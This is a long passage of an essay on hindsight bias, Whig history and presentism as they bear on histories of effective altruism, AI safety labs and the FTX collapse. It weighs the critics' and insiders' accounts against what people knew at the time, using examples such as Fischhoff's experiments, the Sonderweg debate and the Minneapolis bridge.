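Psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome of an event affects people's estimates of how likely it was. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Few of the students knew anything about the war. He listed four possible results: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group read the passage alone. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving one of the results as what really happened, a different one for each group. All the students then estimated how likely each result had been, judging from the facts in the passage.

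Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average chance of about 34%, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. The average for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who believed the Gurkhas had won. The Gurkhas actually lost, so a false ending had much the same effect as a true one. The result students believed also changed which facts in the passage they thought mattered. When Fischhoff asked others to answer as if they had not known the result, they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

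This is hindsight bias, which later researchers have found many times, though the effect is usually modest. In 1991 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of about 0.17. A 2004 analysis of 95 studies by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues put the difference between people who knew an outcome and people who did not at about 0.39 standard deviations. With a difference that size, the average person who knows the outcome rates it as more predictable than about 65% of people who don't know it do. This gives reason to discount claims that everybody should have seen FTX's collapse coming, but the bias is far too small to show that nobody could have foreseen it.

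Explaining how the opposite result might have come about is one of the few things that reduce the bias, and it is close to Morson's remedy. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that people who did this first thought the actual result had been less predictable.

#### The choice of evidence

Hindsight also affects which evidence a historian looks for. Møller (2020), in *Reading History Forward*, gives an example from research on trade unions. In some countries unions run the unemployment insurance, and studies of the years after 1960 showed that more workers join unions there. Scholars inferred from this later effect that left-wing parties must have set up these schemes before the Second World War to strengthen the unions. When two researchers collected data going back to 1900, they found that the schemes had not raised membership in the early decades, and that their supporters had usually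 been social liberals. The larger socialist parties had mostly wanted the state to run the insurance.

Møller found the same fault in research on medieval parliaments, including his own. Political scientists defined a parliament as a body that restrains the king, because that is what parliaments later did, and then asked which social forces had been strong enough to restrain him. But the first parliaments met when the king wanted them to and helped him govern.

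Historians of AI safety may make a similar mistake. In 2026, much safety research takes place inside frontier labs and makes their products easier to sell. A historian who starts from there may define AI safety as something that serves AI companies, and then read this purpose into mailing lists from 2003, when no such companies existed.

### The two kinds of history in five steps

The resemblance between Whig history and the histories of decline is easiest to see if we break both into steps. The right-hand column gives the crudest version of a decline story, which few critics would accept as their own.

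| Step | Whig history of religious liberty | AI safety as a decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the ending | Modern toleration | A dangerous race between AI companies |
| 2. Pick ancestors that resemble it | Luther, who defied the Pope | Safety researchers who improved language models |
| 3. Treat the likeness as an essence | Protestantism is by nature a religion of freedom | AI safety was always a plan to build AI |
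| 4. Drop the alternatives | Liberty was bound to win | Nobody else would have started the race |
| 5. Pass judgement | We should thank Luther | We should blame AI safety |

Sentences from real texts fit some of these steps much better than others. A useful test case is the 2026 post *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. In it, the blogger henryaj, who joined effective altruism in about 2013, tells a short version of the insiders' story.

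Where henryaj ends the story affects how earlier work appears in it. Near the end, henryaj writes "There's no way back" after describing how a Chinese lab had released an open model nearly as good as one of Anthropic's at a fraction of the price. In a story that ends there, the 2017 work on human feedback is an early step towards a race between superpowers. If the story had ended in 2019, the same work would have been a clever way to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. The later ending is sensible, since the race matters far more than the backflips, but the facts did not require henryaj to choose it.

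According to the post, effective altruists supplied two things "essential for building the dangerous thing": RLHF and the scaling laws. Both did go into the modern chatbot, but so did Nvidia's chips and the transformer, the design nearly all language models depend on, which Google researchers published in 2017. Neither the chips nor the transformer came out of AI safety. The post omits them because it is about what effective altruists contributed. That is a fair subject, but a reader who knows only this list will overestimate their share, which is Butterfield's problem of the price of the suit.

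The outside critics are more exposed than the insiders to the charge of treating a resemblance between early and late as a fixed nature that was there all along. Hao says that the movement's brand of AI safety was in OpenAI's "DNA", and Crary finds an uncritical attitude to existing institutions in longtermism's "philosophical DNA". Crary at least argues for the connection, explaining how a detached way of measuring wellbeing would lead people to overlook injustice, and a reader can check that argument without looking at FTX. Hao relies more on the metaphor. The post on being right about AI avoids the charge, because its point is that people did something they had never wanted to do.

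Whig history is faulted for dropping the alternatives, and henryaj's post is inconsistent about them. "The counterfactual is unknown, admittedly", henryaj writes, and perhaps it would all have happened anyway. But a few lines earlier, henryaj says flatly that without the scaling laws "there would have been no appetite" for spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The post then gives some evidence, from Hao, that Amodei pressed for a huge model while many of his colleagues doubted it would work. That is better than assuming the answer, but it concerns only one company. Google had more money and more chips than OpenAI, and it is harder to say what Google would have done.

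Butterfield complained that the Whig method lets a historian decide that the Whig politician Charles James Fox was fighting to save liberty from his rival William Pitt, whatever research might turn up about either man. Ngo's verdict that people who achieve the opposite of their goals "can't be trusted with great power" could work in the same way, because almost any bad result would confirm it. But Ngo did change his mind about both the scaling-laws paper and RLHF when readers gave him evidence.

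The pattern is real, but no single critic seems to follow all five steps in a careful text. Readers may complete the pattern themselves by remembering the ending and the verdict but forgetting the qualifications.

### The same past as a triumph

henryaj wrote the post in reply to Dylan Matthews, a former Vox journalist who had told nearly the same history as a success. In 2015 Matthews went to an effective altruism conference expecting to hear about malaria nets and farm animals, and found that most people wanted to talk about AI. He wrote an article worrying that the movement was about to waste itself on a technology that didn't exist. Eleven years later he said he had been obviously wrong.

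Matthews remembered three people from the conference. Chris Olah went on to pioneer the study of what happens inside neural networks, and co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell now shapes Claude's character. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, a well-regarded safety organisation. All three had bet their careers on AI becoming enormously important, and Matthews concluded that he should trust the predictions of people like them much more than he used to.

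This is a more ordinary kind of Whig history. It ends with AI transforming the world, and the ancestors are the people who predicted it. Matthews admits that he doesn't remember everyone he talked to in 2015, and the three people he names all became prominent, so he probably remembers selectively. Somebody else at that conference may have been equally confident about an idea that came to nothing. Matthews also works for the foundation that used to be called Open Philanthropy, which gives him some reason to like this version of events, though he discloses this, and his change of mind is plainly embarrassing for a journalist.

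"But sometimes being right is worse," henryaj answers, and compares effective altruists to virologists who were right that viruses are dangerous but whose experiments, according to one disputed theory, caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Anthropic is the best example of the same material being used in both stories. Matthews cites Olah's part in founding it to show how much a person could achieve by taking AI seriously in 2015, while henryaj cites its founding to show how people who feared a technology ended up building it. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for keeping Claude from the public until ChatGPT was out, but henryaj mentions that a private preview of Claude came before ChatGPT, as a sign of how far the company had already gone.

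The reply also describes an alternative that was not taken. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb, kept his findings quiet, and urged his colleagues to do the same. He pressed the American government to build a bomb first only when he feared that Germany was building one. henryaj suggests that the effective altruists went straight to Szilard's second plan when nobody was obviously racing them. Whether or not the comparison is fair, it shows that henryaj thinks people had a choice.

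The two posts disagree less than the two books about the Dust Bowl. Matthews is judging effective altruists' forecasts and henryaj is judging their effects, and people can correctly predict something and then help cause it. But if effective altruists brought powerful AI forward by several years, then part of what looks like foresight was their own doing, and Matthews's reason for trusting them is a little weaker than he thinks. So henryaj's sad ending can cast some doubt on Matthews's happy one. The reverse is much less true, because nobody accuses the founders of Anthropic of underestimating AI.

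### German history as a road to 1933

Historians have already argued at length about a story of this kind. After the Second World War, they needed to explain why Germany, and not Britain or France, had produced Hitler. By the 1970s, Hans-Ulrich Wehler and others had an influential answer, which German historians call the *Sonderweg*, or special path. They argued that Germany built a modern economy in the nineteenth century, but its middle class never took power from the landowners, the army and the officials. These old elites blocked democracy for as long as they could and helped to destroy it when it came.

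Before the First World War, many German historians thought their country had followed its own path and was better for it, with a strong and cultured state instead of squabbling parliaments. The later historians agreed that Germany had followed its own path, but thought it was worse for it. Their work has as good a claim as any to be called Whig history in reverse.

The British historians David Blackbourn and Geoff Eley attacked the thesis in a German book in 1980 and in an expanded English version, *The Peculiarities of German History*, in 1984. They asked which country had followed the normal path. The thesis assumed that in Britain a confident middle class had beaten the aristocracy and set up a liberal state, but British aristocrats were still running cabinets in the late nineteenth century. German businessmen and lawyers had obtained much of what they wanted without a revolution, including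 secure property, a modern code of law and a busy public life of clubs and newspapers. Blackbourn and Eley did not deny that Nazism had German causes, but they objected to treating everything before 1933 as a preparation for it, and they thought the thesis gave too little weight to what happened after 1914.

Wehler replied angrily, but he and his ally Jürgen Kocka later defended a narrower thesis. Kocka argued that historians still had to explain why the Depression destroyed democracy in Germany but not in other industrial countries. Møller cites the debate as a case of historians reading history backward, but its outcome was fairly constructive. Historians gave up much of the grand story about a failed middle class and kept asking about the particular weaknesses that helped Hitler.

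The question about the normal path is the part of this that applies best to AI safety. A critic who says that effective altruism went wrong because of its dependence on billionaires, or its faith in a few clever men, is assuming some normal path for comparison. Compared with an ideal movement that takes no tainted money and makes no bad friends, every real movement has followed a special path. The critic therefore needs real examples, such as how universities treated their own disgraced donors, or how technology companies with no interest in safety behaved when they had a chance to grow. Some of the replies to Hao make this comparison, and it weakens her case about OpenAI's growth more than any complaint about hindsight could.

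### Where the mirror image fails

Butterfield says in his preface that Whig historians "praise revolutions provided they have been successful", and that their story is "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". Ngo, Ellen and Gebru instead accuse people who have won, and who now control some of the most valuable companies in the world. The Whig historian's approval of the present is comfortable and easy to mistake for insight, but a critic with something to lose is less likely to make that particular mistake.

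This defence works for the labs but barely for FTX. Most of the histories that condemn Bankman-Fried were written after he was bankrupt and under suspicion, when he was on his way to prison and blaming him took no courage. The defence is even weaker for the story of a coup by doomsayers at OpenAI. Once Altman was back in charge, that story became traditional Whig history, in which the man who builds the future defeats the people who stand in its way.

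These accounts may also flatter the critics who wrote them, as Whig history flatters the present. A story in which everything got worse makes early objectors look wise, and several of these critics objected early. Torres had warned about longtermism before FTX failed. Ngo gives MIRI's early circle the most favorable role in his story, and admits that he has an interest in doing so.

The insiders also differ from the Whigs in what they think happened. Butterfield complained that Whig historians treat an outcome as a purpose somebody achieved, when very often it is a purpose that went wrong. He preferred to see the modern world as the result of "a clash of wills", a result neither side had wanted. In Ngo's very similar story, researchers set out to make AI safe, but their work combined with Altman's ambitions and Microsoft's money to produce a race that most of the researchers had hoped to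 prevent. One could say of Christiano what Butterfield said of Luther: we do not know where he would have been if his movement "had not chimed with the ambitions of princes".

Gebru and Torres are closer to the Whigs than Ngo is, and the charge of Whig history damages their argument much more. In their account, the people who wanted AGI a generation ago set out to create superior beings, and the companies are now carrying out that plan. Butterfield thought a historian could trace events "with some probability" from one generation to the next, but could not follow a single cause through three or four. Ngo covers about ten years, and could check his links by asking the people involved. Gebru and Torres connect the eugenicists of the 1920s to an engineer at OpenAI a century later, and at several points the link is a similarity between two sets of ideas.

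Taken literally, Butterfield's standard would rule out too much. He says the only safe statement about causes is that the whole of the past produced the whole of the present. By that rule we could not say that FTX's customers lost their money because Bankman-Fried took it. Butterfield plainly did not want historians to stop there, since he admits that they have to abridge and asks only that they not change the meaning. His warning is most useful when a writer moves quickly from a distant likeness to a firm verdict.

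A conclusion can be true even if the method behind it is bad. A critic could choose evidence in the way Butterfield describes and still be right that effective altruists trusted Bankman-Fried too easily. The charge gives readers a reason to look for what the critic left out, but if they find nothing that matters, the critic's conclusion stands.

Butterfield and the critics also want different things from the past. He wrote that the historian "is always forgiving sins by the mere fact" of finding out why they happened. Luther is dead, so forgiving him does no harm. But Amodei and Altman are still making decisions, and Ngo and Ellen want other people to decide whether to work for the two men. That is a reason to judge them partly by results, and one that Butterfield never had to consider.

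## The defence of judging the past by its outcome

Historians often describe an event in words that nobody could have used when it happened. The American philosopher Arthur Danto argued in the 1960s that they can't avoid this, because much of what matters about an event depends on what came later. If he was right, knowing how things turned out doesn't by itself discredit the critics of AI safety. But they also blame people and claim to have found lasting faults, and both need a stronger defence.

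### Sentences that become true later

Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who writes down everything at the moment it happens, including other people's thoughts. As van den Akker explains in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025), even this chronicler could not have written in 1618 that the Thirty Years War was beginning, because nobody knew how long the war would last. Danto called such statements narrative sentences. They describe one event but refer to at least two, and they are true only if the later event also happens. Someone who watches a neighbour plant a rose can't yet describe him as planting a prize-winning rose, because it hasn't won anything.

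"In 2012 MacAskill met the man who would bring down FTX" is a narrative sentence. It is true, and it contains information that a full transcript of their lunch would not, because FTX did not exist for another seven years.

The sentence is true only if both events happened, but it does not imply that FTX's collapse was inevitable or even likely. The war that broke out in 1618 could have ended in 1620, in which case historians would not call it the Thirty Years' War. If Bankman-Fried had stayed at Jane Street, the sentence about MacAskill would never have become true.

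It does not blame MacAskill either. We usually blame people for what they knew or could have found out, and no inquiry in 2012 could have revealed that Bankman-Fried would bring down FTX. Merely having met him does not make someone responsible for the collapse.

Danto contrasted narrative sentences with descriptions of projects, such as "planting a rose". A person can know that he is planting a rose, and the description stays true even if the rose dies. Some narrative sentences can mislead because they look like descriptions of projects. "Starting the Thirty Years War" sounds like something a person could set out to do, but in 1618 a person could only set out to start a war. "In 2017 Christiano was starting the chatbot boom" likewise makes his work on human feedback sound like a plan for ChatGPT. His project was to train machines on people's preferences, and the boom came later.

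*What did Danto show?*, a recent preprint by a philosopher, accepts all this but denies that it makes history special. Biologists also have to wait many generations to tell whether a split in a population has started a new species. The preprint also distinguishes facts that don't exist yet from facts that people fail to recognise. In 1831, for example, Charles Darwin searched a Welsh valley for fossils and missed the scored rocks and stranded boulders that glaciers had left all around him. He later wrote that this evidence was as plain as the remains of a burnt-down house.

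This distinction matters for blame. A critic cannot reasonably ask what MacAskill missed at his lunch with Bankman-Fried in 2012, because there was no fraud at FTX to discover then. By 2021 there was one, and although Bankman-Fried was hiding it, a critic can reasonably ask what his friends missed.

Narrative sentences are not always innocent, though. Danto said that writers often use them "to justify the mention" of something that readers would otherwise think unimportant. No historian would include the sentence about the dentist. A writer who includes the lunch suggests that it mattered, and readers may infer blame. A fair account would say what the lunch changed, which was probably Bankman-Fried's choice of career.

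### The kinds of presentism

Presentism means interpreting the past through the concerns of the present, and most historians use the word as an insult. *In Defense of Presentism* (Armitage, 2020) cites a 2002 column by a president of the American Historical Association, titled "Against Presentism", which began by asking who wasn't against it. The word's defenders, many of them historians and philosophers of science, reply that it covers several practices, some of them harmless or unavoidable.

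Oreskes (2013), in *Why I Am a Presentist*, distinguishes three kinds of presentism. Substantive presentism means assuming that the past was much like the present. Methodological presentism means using recent events to explain older ones, as if the Arab Spring could explain the French Revolution. She thinks historians are right to avoid both. Motivational presentism means choosing a subject because it matters now, and she thinks every historian does this. American universities, for example, offer many courses on the American Civil War and few on the English one.

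"Like funerals, history-writing is for the living," says Chang (2020) in *Presentist History for Pluralist Science*. Chang distinguishes Whiggism, which treats past science as an imperfect version of today's, from triumphalism, which sides with whoever won. Emancipatory history shows that what now seems inevitable came from choices, so that people can choose again. Chang's own pluralist history looks for good ideas that the winners left behind.

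A history of AI safety could be presentist in any of these ways.

| Kind of presentism | What a historian of AI safety might do |
|---|---|
| Substantive | Assume that people on a mailing list in 2003 saw AI companies as we do |
| Methodological | Explain the first institutes by watching how the labs behave in 2026 |
| Motivational | Study the 2017 work on human feedback because of today's AI race |
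| Whiggish | Rank early researchers by how nearly they anticipated today's methods |
| Triumphalist | Side with Altman because he won the board fight |
| Emancipatory | Show which choices led to the race, so that people can choose differently |
| Pluralist | Recover research that the field dropped when language models took over |

Ngo's history is mainly motivational and emancipatory. He writes about the past decade to change what people do next, which is a respectable reason to write history.

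Historians even use hindsight to define their subject. Nick Tosh argued in *Anachronism and retrospective explanation* (2003) that historians of science depend on identifying the activities that modern science descended from, which the people involved could not have done at the time. He thought this did little harm to historians' methods. Similarly, when Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote about "Friendly AI" in the early 2000s, nobody knew which of their ideas would grow into a field. *In Defense of Causal Presentism* extends the argument by proposing that historians of science study whatever helped to cause today's science. A critic who starts from the AI race and asks what caused it does much the same.

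Chang also defends explaining people's actions in terms they would have rejected. A historian may reasonably conclude that racism drove somebody who would have sincerely denied it. By the same reasoning, Crary can argue that longtermism serves the rich even though longtermists don't see it that way. But a critic who discounts such denials has to say what evidence would count against the explanation.

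Even historians sympathetic to presentism have doubts about it. Armitage worries that tracing the past events that produced the present may be Whig history again, because the historian keeps what connects with the present and drops the rest. Hull (1979) defended presentism but called certain forms of it undesirable and avoidable. Oreskes notes that histories of decline are presentist too. She admits that historians' motives may affect their methods, and thinks that being aware of the danger helps "to a certain extent".

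That extent may be small, because the students in Fischhoff's experiments could not fully ignore the outcome even when he asked them to. The presentists therefore defend the critics' choice of question well, but they defend the critics' answers much less well.

Oreskes also thinks that historians can understand why people acted and still condemn them, as historians of the tobacco industry do. Stanton Glantz, a researcher who wanted to reduce smoking, helped make a huge collection of the industry's documents public, and historians with other interests now use it too. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was useful in a similar way because, although his motives were partisan, it produced sworn testimony that anyone can check.

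### What a collapse can reveal

Critics of AI safety could say that FTX exposed a weakness that had been in effective altruism all along, as a collapse can expose a flaw in a bridge. On 1 August 2007 a motorway bridge in Minneapolis fell into the Mississippi, killing 13 people. Federal investigators found that a design error in the 1960s had left some of the steel plates joining its beams only about half as thick as they should have been. The bridge had carried traffic for forty years with this flaw, and most people learned of it only from the collapse.

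Courts often have to decide how much they can infer about a decision from its bad result. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) argues that bad outcomes can indicate bad decisions. By her standard, an outcome supports one side to the extent that it would be more likely under that side's version of the facts than under the other side's.

An invented example shows how much we can learn from a single outcome. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 charitable movements are dangerously trusting of rich donors. Over 20 years, 3% of these suffer an enormous fraud by a donor, compared with 1% of the other 800. That makes six frauds among the trusting movements and eight among the rest. If all we know about a movement is that it suffered such a fraud, the chance that it was one of the trusting ones is 6 in 14, or about 43%. That is more than double the original 20%, but the movement was still probably an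 ordinary one. A second, independent fraud would raise the chance to about 69%.

Real critics don't have such figures. They can also come up with the weakness after seeing the fraud, and almost any outcome looks likely under a theory built to explain it.

Hedden's bolder argument, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, is that learning an outcome should often change our view of what people could have predicted. He gives two reasons. First, outsiders rarely have all the evidence that the people involved had. An experienced railway worker has noticed things about a stretch of track that no juror will read about, so a derailment is some sign that the worker had cause for concern. Second, we can misread the evidence we do have. In one example, someone studying a chemical can't remember which of two versions of a formula is correct. The first gives a 99.9% chance of cancer after exposure, and the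 second gives 0.1%. If a person exposed to the chemical then gets cancer, the first version is probably right, and the data pointed to danger all along.

Hedden's argument is a good reply to anyone who dismisses every "they should have known" as hindsight bias. But he assumes that evidence usually points towards the truth, and he makes an exception for a case in which an evil demon plants misleading evidence. A fraudster does the same on a smaller scale. Bankman-Fried told customers that their deposits were safe, so the discovery of the theft is weak evidence that customers or grantees had seen signs of it, and better evidence that the colleagues who worked with him every day had. The argument fits the labs better than FTX, because the labs published much of the research that critics now complain about.

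Hedden also accepts that people can adjust their views too far. Lawyers similarly debate whether courts should treat outcomes as evidence of fault. According to Pelled (2023), in *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, opponents think hindsight distorts people's estimates, while supporters think people are properly taking new information into account. Both sides could be right if an outcome is real evidence but people give it too much weight.

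A critic who wants to treat a scandal like the Minneapolis bridge therefore needs more than the bad outcome. Among other things, the critic needs to explain how the earlier fault would produce that outcome, because there is nearly always something else to blame. Workers had put heavy building materials on the bridge the day it collapsed, but the investigators concluded that plates of the proper thickness would have carried the load.

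There should also be signs from before the outcome, and they should point to the fault that caused it. Photographs from 2003 showed that some of the plates had already bent. Inspectors had also rated the bridge "structurally deficient" since 1991, which looked like a prediction after the collapse. But they were worried about other problems, such as rust and cracks, that did not bring the bridge down. Someone who expected longtermism to do some kind of harm is in a similar position when the harm turns out to be the theft of customers' deposits.

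Finally, similar cases should have ended in similar ways. For example, plates of this type had buckled on a motorway bridge in Ohio in 1996. The critic also has to count the cases that ended well, because a feature that most bridges share can't by itself explain why one fell.

A social movement's failure is harder to explain than a bridge's collapse. Nobody can calculate how much money a movement can take before its judgement fails, and few movements resemble effective altruism closely enough for a fair comparison. Critics should therefore usually claim less than an engineer would, but the same uncertainty means that the movement's defenders can't be very confident that FTX was just bad luck.

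### When things really got worse

Hunters reduced the American bison from tens of millions to perhaps a thousand in the nineteenth century, and a historian would be wrong to describe this as anything but a decline. The historian Tina Adcock makes a similar point in *Declining Declensionism*, a 2017 post for NiCHE, a network of Canadian environmental historians. She thinks stories of decline will always be with us, if only because they are sometimes the most faithful. But she also reports that one historian asked how often anyone could tell the story of "one damn decline after another", and that others complain such stories are too simple, make the outcome look inevitable and leave readers depressed.

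Some of the critics' claims about AI safety are also plain description. OpenAI replaced most of the directors who had dismissed Altman and later changed its legal structure. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. A historian can say that these safeguards grew weaker without forcing the facts into a story of decline.

But one thing can get worse while another improves. In a 2016 post for NiCHE, the historian Mark McLaughlin writes that he used to teach the history of the Mactaquac dam, which New Brunswick built in the late 1960s, as a story of loss. He did so because the dam flooded farms and Indigenous land and blocked the migration of salmon. Then a colleague pointed out that the dam had also prompted the first comprehensive programme to reduce pollution along the St. John River. Sewage and pulp-mill waste would have collected behind the dam, so governments had to deal with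 them.

AI safety has a similarly mixed record. Some companies weakened their safeguards, but many more people took up safety research and governments began to test advanced models. These gains don't cancel the losses, so a critic should say exactly what declined. It is fairly easy to check whether OpenAI's board lost power, but much harder to check Ngo's claim that the community lost its intellectual clarity.

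### Learning without blame

An institution can learn from a disaster even if nobody was at fault for failing to foresee it. After the Minneapolis collapse, the federal highway authorities recommended that bridge owners check the strength of such plates, something inspectors had not routinely done. This advice was useful whether or not the earlier inspectors were to blame.

Van den Akker begins his book with an episode from the *Odyssey* in which Telemachus leaves an armoury door open and his father's enemies arm themselves. Telemachus had not meant to leave it open, but he tells his father that nobody else is to blame. People often take responsibility for harm they never intended. MacAskill could likewise regret what followed from the lunch, and help charities check their donors more carefully, without having done anything wrong in 2012.

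People who know how events ended may learn the wrong lesson from them. PSNet's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (2005), a patient-safety website's summary of Fischhoff's experiments, mentions a commentary that applies his findings to medical errors. A hospital, for example, might decide that a doctor missed an obvious symptom, retrain the doctor, and keep using the confusing chart that hid it.

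Effective altruists could make the same mistake by deciding never to trust another crypto billionaire, since the next dishonest donor may work in property. A rule against taking money from anyone accused of dishonesty would be broader, but it would also turn away honest donors who were falsely accused. An easy precaution, such as asking who controls a donor's accounts, needs much less evidence to justify it than a burdensome one.

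### A test for fair retrospect

A reader who suspects a critic of backshadowing, in Bernstein's sense, can ask five questions:

1. Does the claim describe what happened, say that something tends to happen, or blame somebody?
2. How did the earlier thing help to produce the outcome?
3. What evidence of this existed before the outcome?
4. How did similar cases end, including those without a scandal?
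5. Could the person blamed have seen the evidence and acted on it?

A description of the past only has to be true. A claim that events tended toward an outcome also needs a mechanism, evidence from before the outcome, and similar cases. Blaming someone further requires that they could have known better. A critic whose case depends entirely on knowing the outcome is backshadowing.

The claim that earning to give tends to turn people into fraudsters is weak. There is a possible mechanism, since a person who is getting rich for the good of the world can tell himself that the cause excuses a theft. But the critics have not identified a second large fraud of this kind, and the three FTX colleagues who pleaded guilty were part of the same one. Early doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty would be evidence about him, not about everyone who earns to give. Celsius and Theranos also show that founders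 commit fraud without the doctrine. Blaming MacAskill for not realising the danger when he recommended earning to give to Bankman-Fried is pure backshadowing, because in 2012 he was talking to an undergraduate who had not stolen anything.

There is a much stronger case that safety researchers who join frontier labs tend to make the labs' products more useful. The mechanism is simple, because customers want a model that does what people ask. Sam Marks, who does this kind of research at Anthropic, agrees that progress on alignment makes AI easier to sell. There was evidence for this even before ChatGPT came out, when OpenAI reported that people preferred a small model trained with human feedback to a far larger one without it. Safety research also contributed to chatbots at DeepMind and Anthropic, but the three labs are not independent cases, because people moved between them. A careful critic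 would also count the safety research that left products unchanged.

Even so, it is fair to use hindsight here, and there is good evidence for the tendency. How much blame someone deserves depends on what they could have known when they joined. In 2017 Christiano could have worked out that a more obedient model would be more useful, but he could not have known about ChatGPT or the race that followed it. A researcher who joins a lab to do the same work in 2026 knows about both.

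## What was known and said before the outcomes

The people who complained about Bankman-Fried in 2018, or about OpenAI in 2015, did not know how events would end. Their criticism is therefore the best check on hindsight, as long as readers ask what each person predicted and when. Someone who called Bankman-Fried a liar in 2018 was right about him, but did not predict the theft of billions of dollars from customers of FTX, which did not exist yet.

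### The warnings from Alameda

Bankman-Fried founded Alameda in the autumn of 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruists supplied most of the early staff and the first money, and the founders planned to give away half the profits. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that the company quickly ran into trouble. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, recalled that the company didn't know how much money it had, because nobody had kept a clear record of its trades. Colleagues also believed that Bankman-Fried had agreed to hold 40% of the firm, and then found that he had registered himself as its only owner.

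In early April 2018, four executives at Alameda Research called Sam Bankman-Fried to a meeting in Berkeley, offered to buy him out and threatened to leave if he refused. In a document they had prepared, they accused him of "gross negligence", of "misreporting numbers" and of failing to tell investors about poor results. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. He walked out without speaking and came back the next day to refuse. All four resigned, along with about half of the 30 employees.

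Mac Aulay and others took their complaints to the movement's leaders before that meeting and for months after it. According to TIME, at least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who later ran the Future Fund, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy also heard warnings. People who knew about these conversations said the leaders attributed the trouble to ordinary start-up quarrels, and one person complained in an email that MacAskill had dismissed it as "rumor". A week after the bankruptcy, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) had already reported that the Centre's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices in 2018 and took no action. Bankman-Fried sat on the board of the Centre's American arm until 2019. Semafor disclosed that he was also one of its investors.

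None of the people who gave these warnings foresaw the fraud. They told TIME that they had no "smoking gun", and they could hardly have had one, since they had left before the fraud began, which prosecutors date to 2019.

Some of the resemblance between the early complaints and the later crime comes from hindsight. Bouscal remembered that Alameda's money was "all one pool", which sounds damning to anyone who knows that customers' deposits later ended up in it. But David Manheim, commenting in 2024 on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), pointed out that Alameda traded on its own account, and that such firms don't normally keep separate pools. The accusation that Bankman-Fried misled investors is harder to explain away. Another commenter called lying to investors close to proof of fraud. If the movement's leaders heard that part of the complaint, they knew of a serious allegation,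 whatever they thought of the person making it.

### How success answered the warnings

MacAskill says he spoke to several of the people who had left Alameda. They described Bankman-Fried as reckless, bad at managing conflict and always inclined to double down, which MacAskill now thinks foreshadowed what happened. But they also predicted that Alameda would fail. When Alameda and FTX made fortunes instead, and famous investors put money in, he concluded that those who had left had been mistaken or that Bankman-Fried had matured.

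Many of those who had left apparently came to agree. MacAskill writes that by 2022 some were advising the Future Fund or taking its grants, while others traded on FTX or kept much of their savings there. He quotes a former employee who had "conceded epistemic defeat" when the predictions of 2018 seemed "comprehensively proven false". Several people who left or cut their investment in 2018 checked MacAskill's account and told him it was accurate.

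A commenter called huw replied that their return was meaningless as evidence, because staying close to FTX meant staying close to money. That is a fair point about jobs and grants but less convincing about savings. Nobody earned a grant by leaving their own money on the exchange, and those who left it there probably thought it was safe.

Another reader noticed that everything MacAskill listed concerned business judgement, whereas TIME's sources said people had told him directly that Bankman-Fried was dishonest. If MacAskill heard both that the company would soon go bust and that its owner lied, FTX's success should have reassured him only about the first.

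In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked by text message whether MacAskill would vouch for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" MacAskill has since said that he only wanted the two men to have a conversation. This is perhaps the hardest of his actions to defend on what he knew at the time, because he could have made the introduction without vouching for Bankman-Fried.

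New worries appeared as FTX grew. Jonas V, who commented on MacAskill's post, found in an old log of predictions a November 2021 estimate that FTX's customers had a 10% chance each year of losing their money. By March 2022 Jonas V had lowered it to 5%. These estimates covered losses from hacking and bad investments, but not fraud. Jonas V also remembered telling someone that FTX was spending recklessly and propping up the price of its own tokens, and later finding that the person had forgotten most of it.

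In January 2022 a Jane Street employee was about to leave for a new crypto firm that Bankman-Fried was funding. In Asterisk's *Michael Lewis’s Blind Side*, the employee recalls that a family friend, a lawyer familiar with financial fraud, expressed alarm about some of the details. The lawyer's knowledge of fraud evidently helped; Jonas V knew more about FTX but less about financial crime.

### Public criticism of the donors

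Rebecca Ackermann's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) criticised effective altruism's dependence on a few rich people. MIT Technology Review published it on 17 October, 25 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Ackermann began with Carrick Flynn, a candidate for Congress in Oregon who lost his primary despite $11 million in support from a political committee that Bankman-Fried had set up. Her larger complaint was that the movement left too many decisions to a small group of like-minded people.

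She drew on earlier critics. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan had objected in 2015 that MacAskill's first book took the outlook of a "benevolent capitalist". In 2021 Luke Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer, who both studied threats to human survival, circulated a paper on how narrow their field was. Kemp told Ackermann that a few funders with "a very particular ideology" were selecting the ideas they liked, perhaps without realising it.

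These critics correctly pointed out the dependence while the money was still coming in, but they worried mainly about its effect on the movement's ideas. Ackermann came closest to anticipating the disaster when she remarked that some crypto executives might be extracting their wealth from the public, though she was expressing a general suspicion of the industry, not accusing FTX. She mentioned the slump in cryptocurrency only as a possible reason for Bankman-Fried to spend less on politics. She expected the wealth of a few billionaires to go on promoting their favourite causes, but Bankman-Fried's stopped doing so within a month.

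In *A response to Rebecca Ackermann's "Inside effective altruism"*, an effective altruist counted 13 false claims and 24 misleading ones in Ackermann's article but accepted that she had written it in good faith. Insiders who read criticism this way can easily dismiss all of it, including the parts that don't depend on the disputed facts. It was clear without Ackermann's article that Bankman-Fried supplied a large share of the movement's money.

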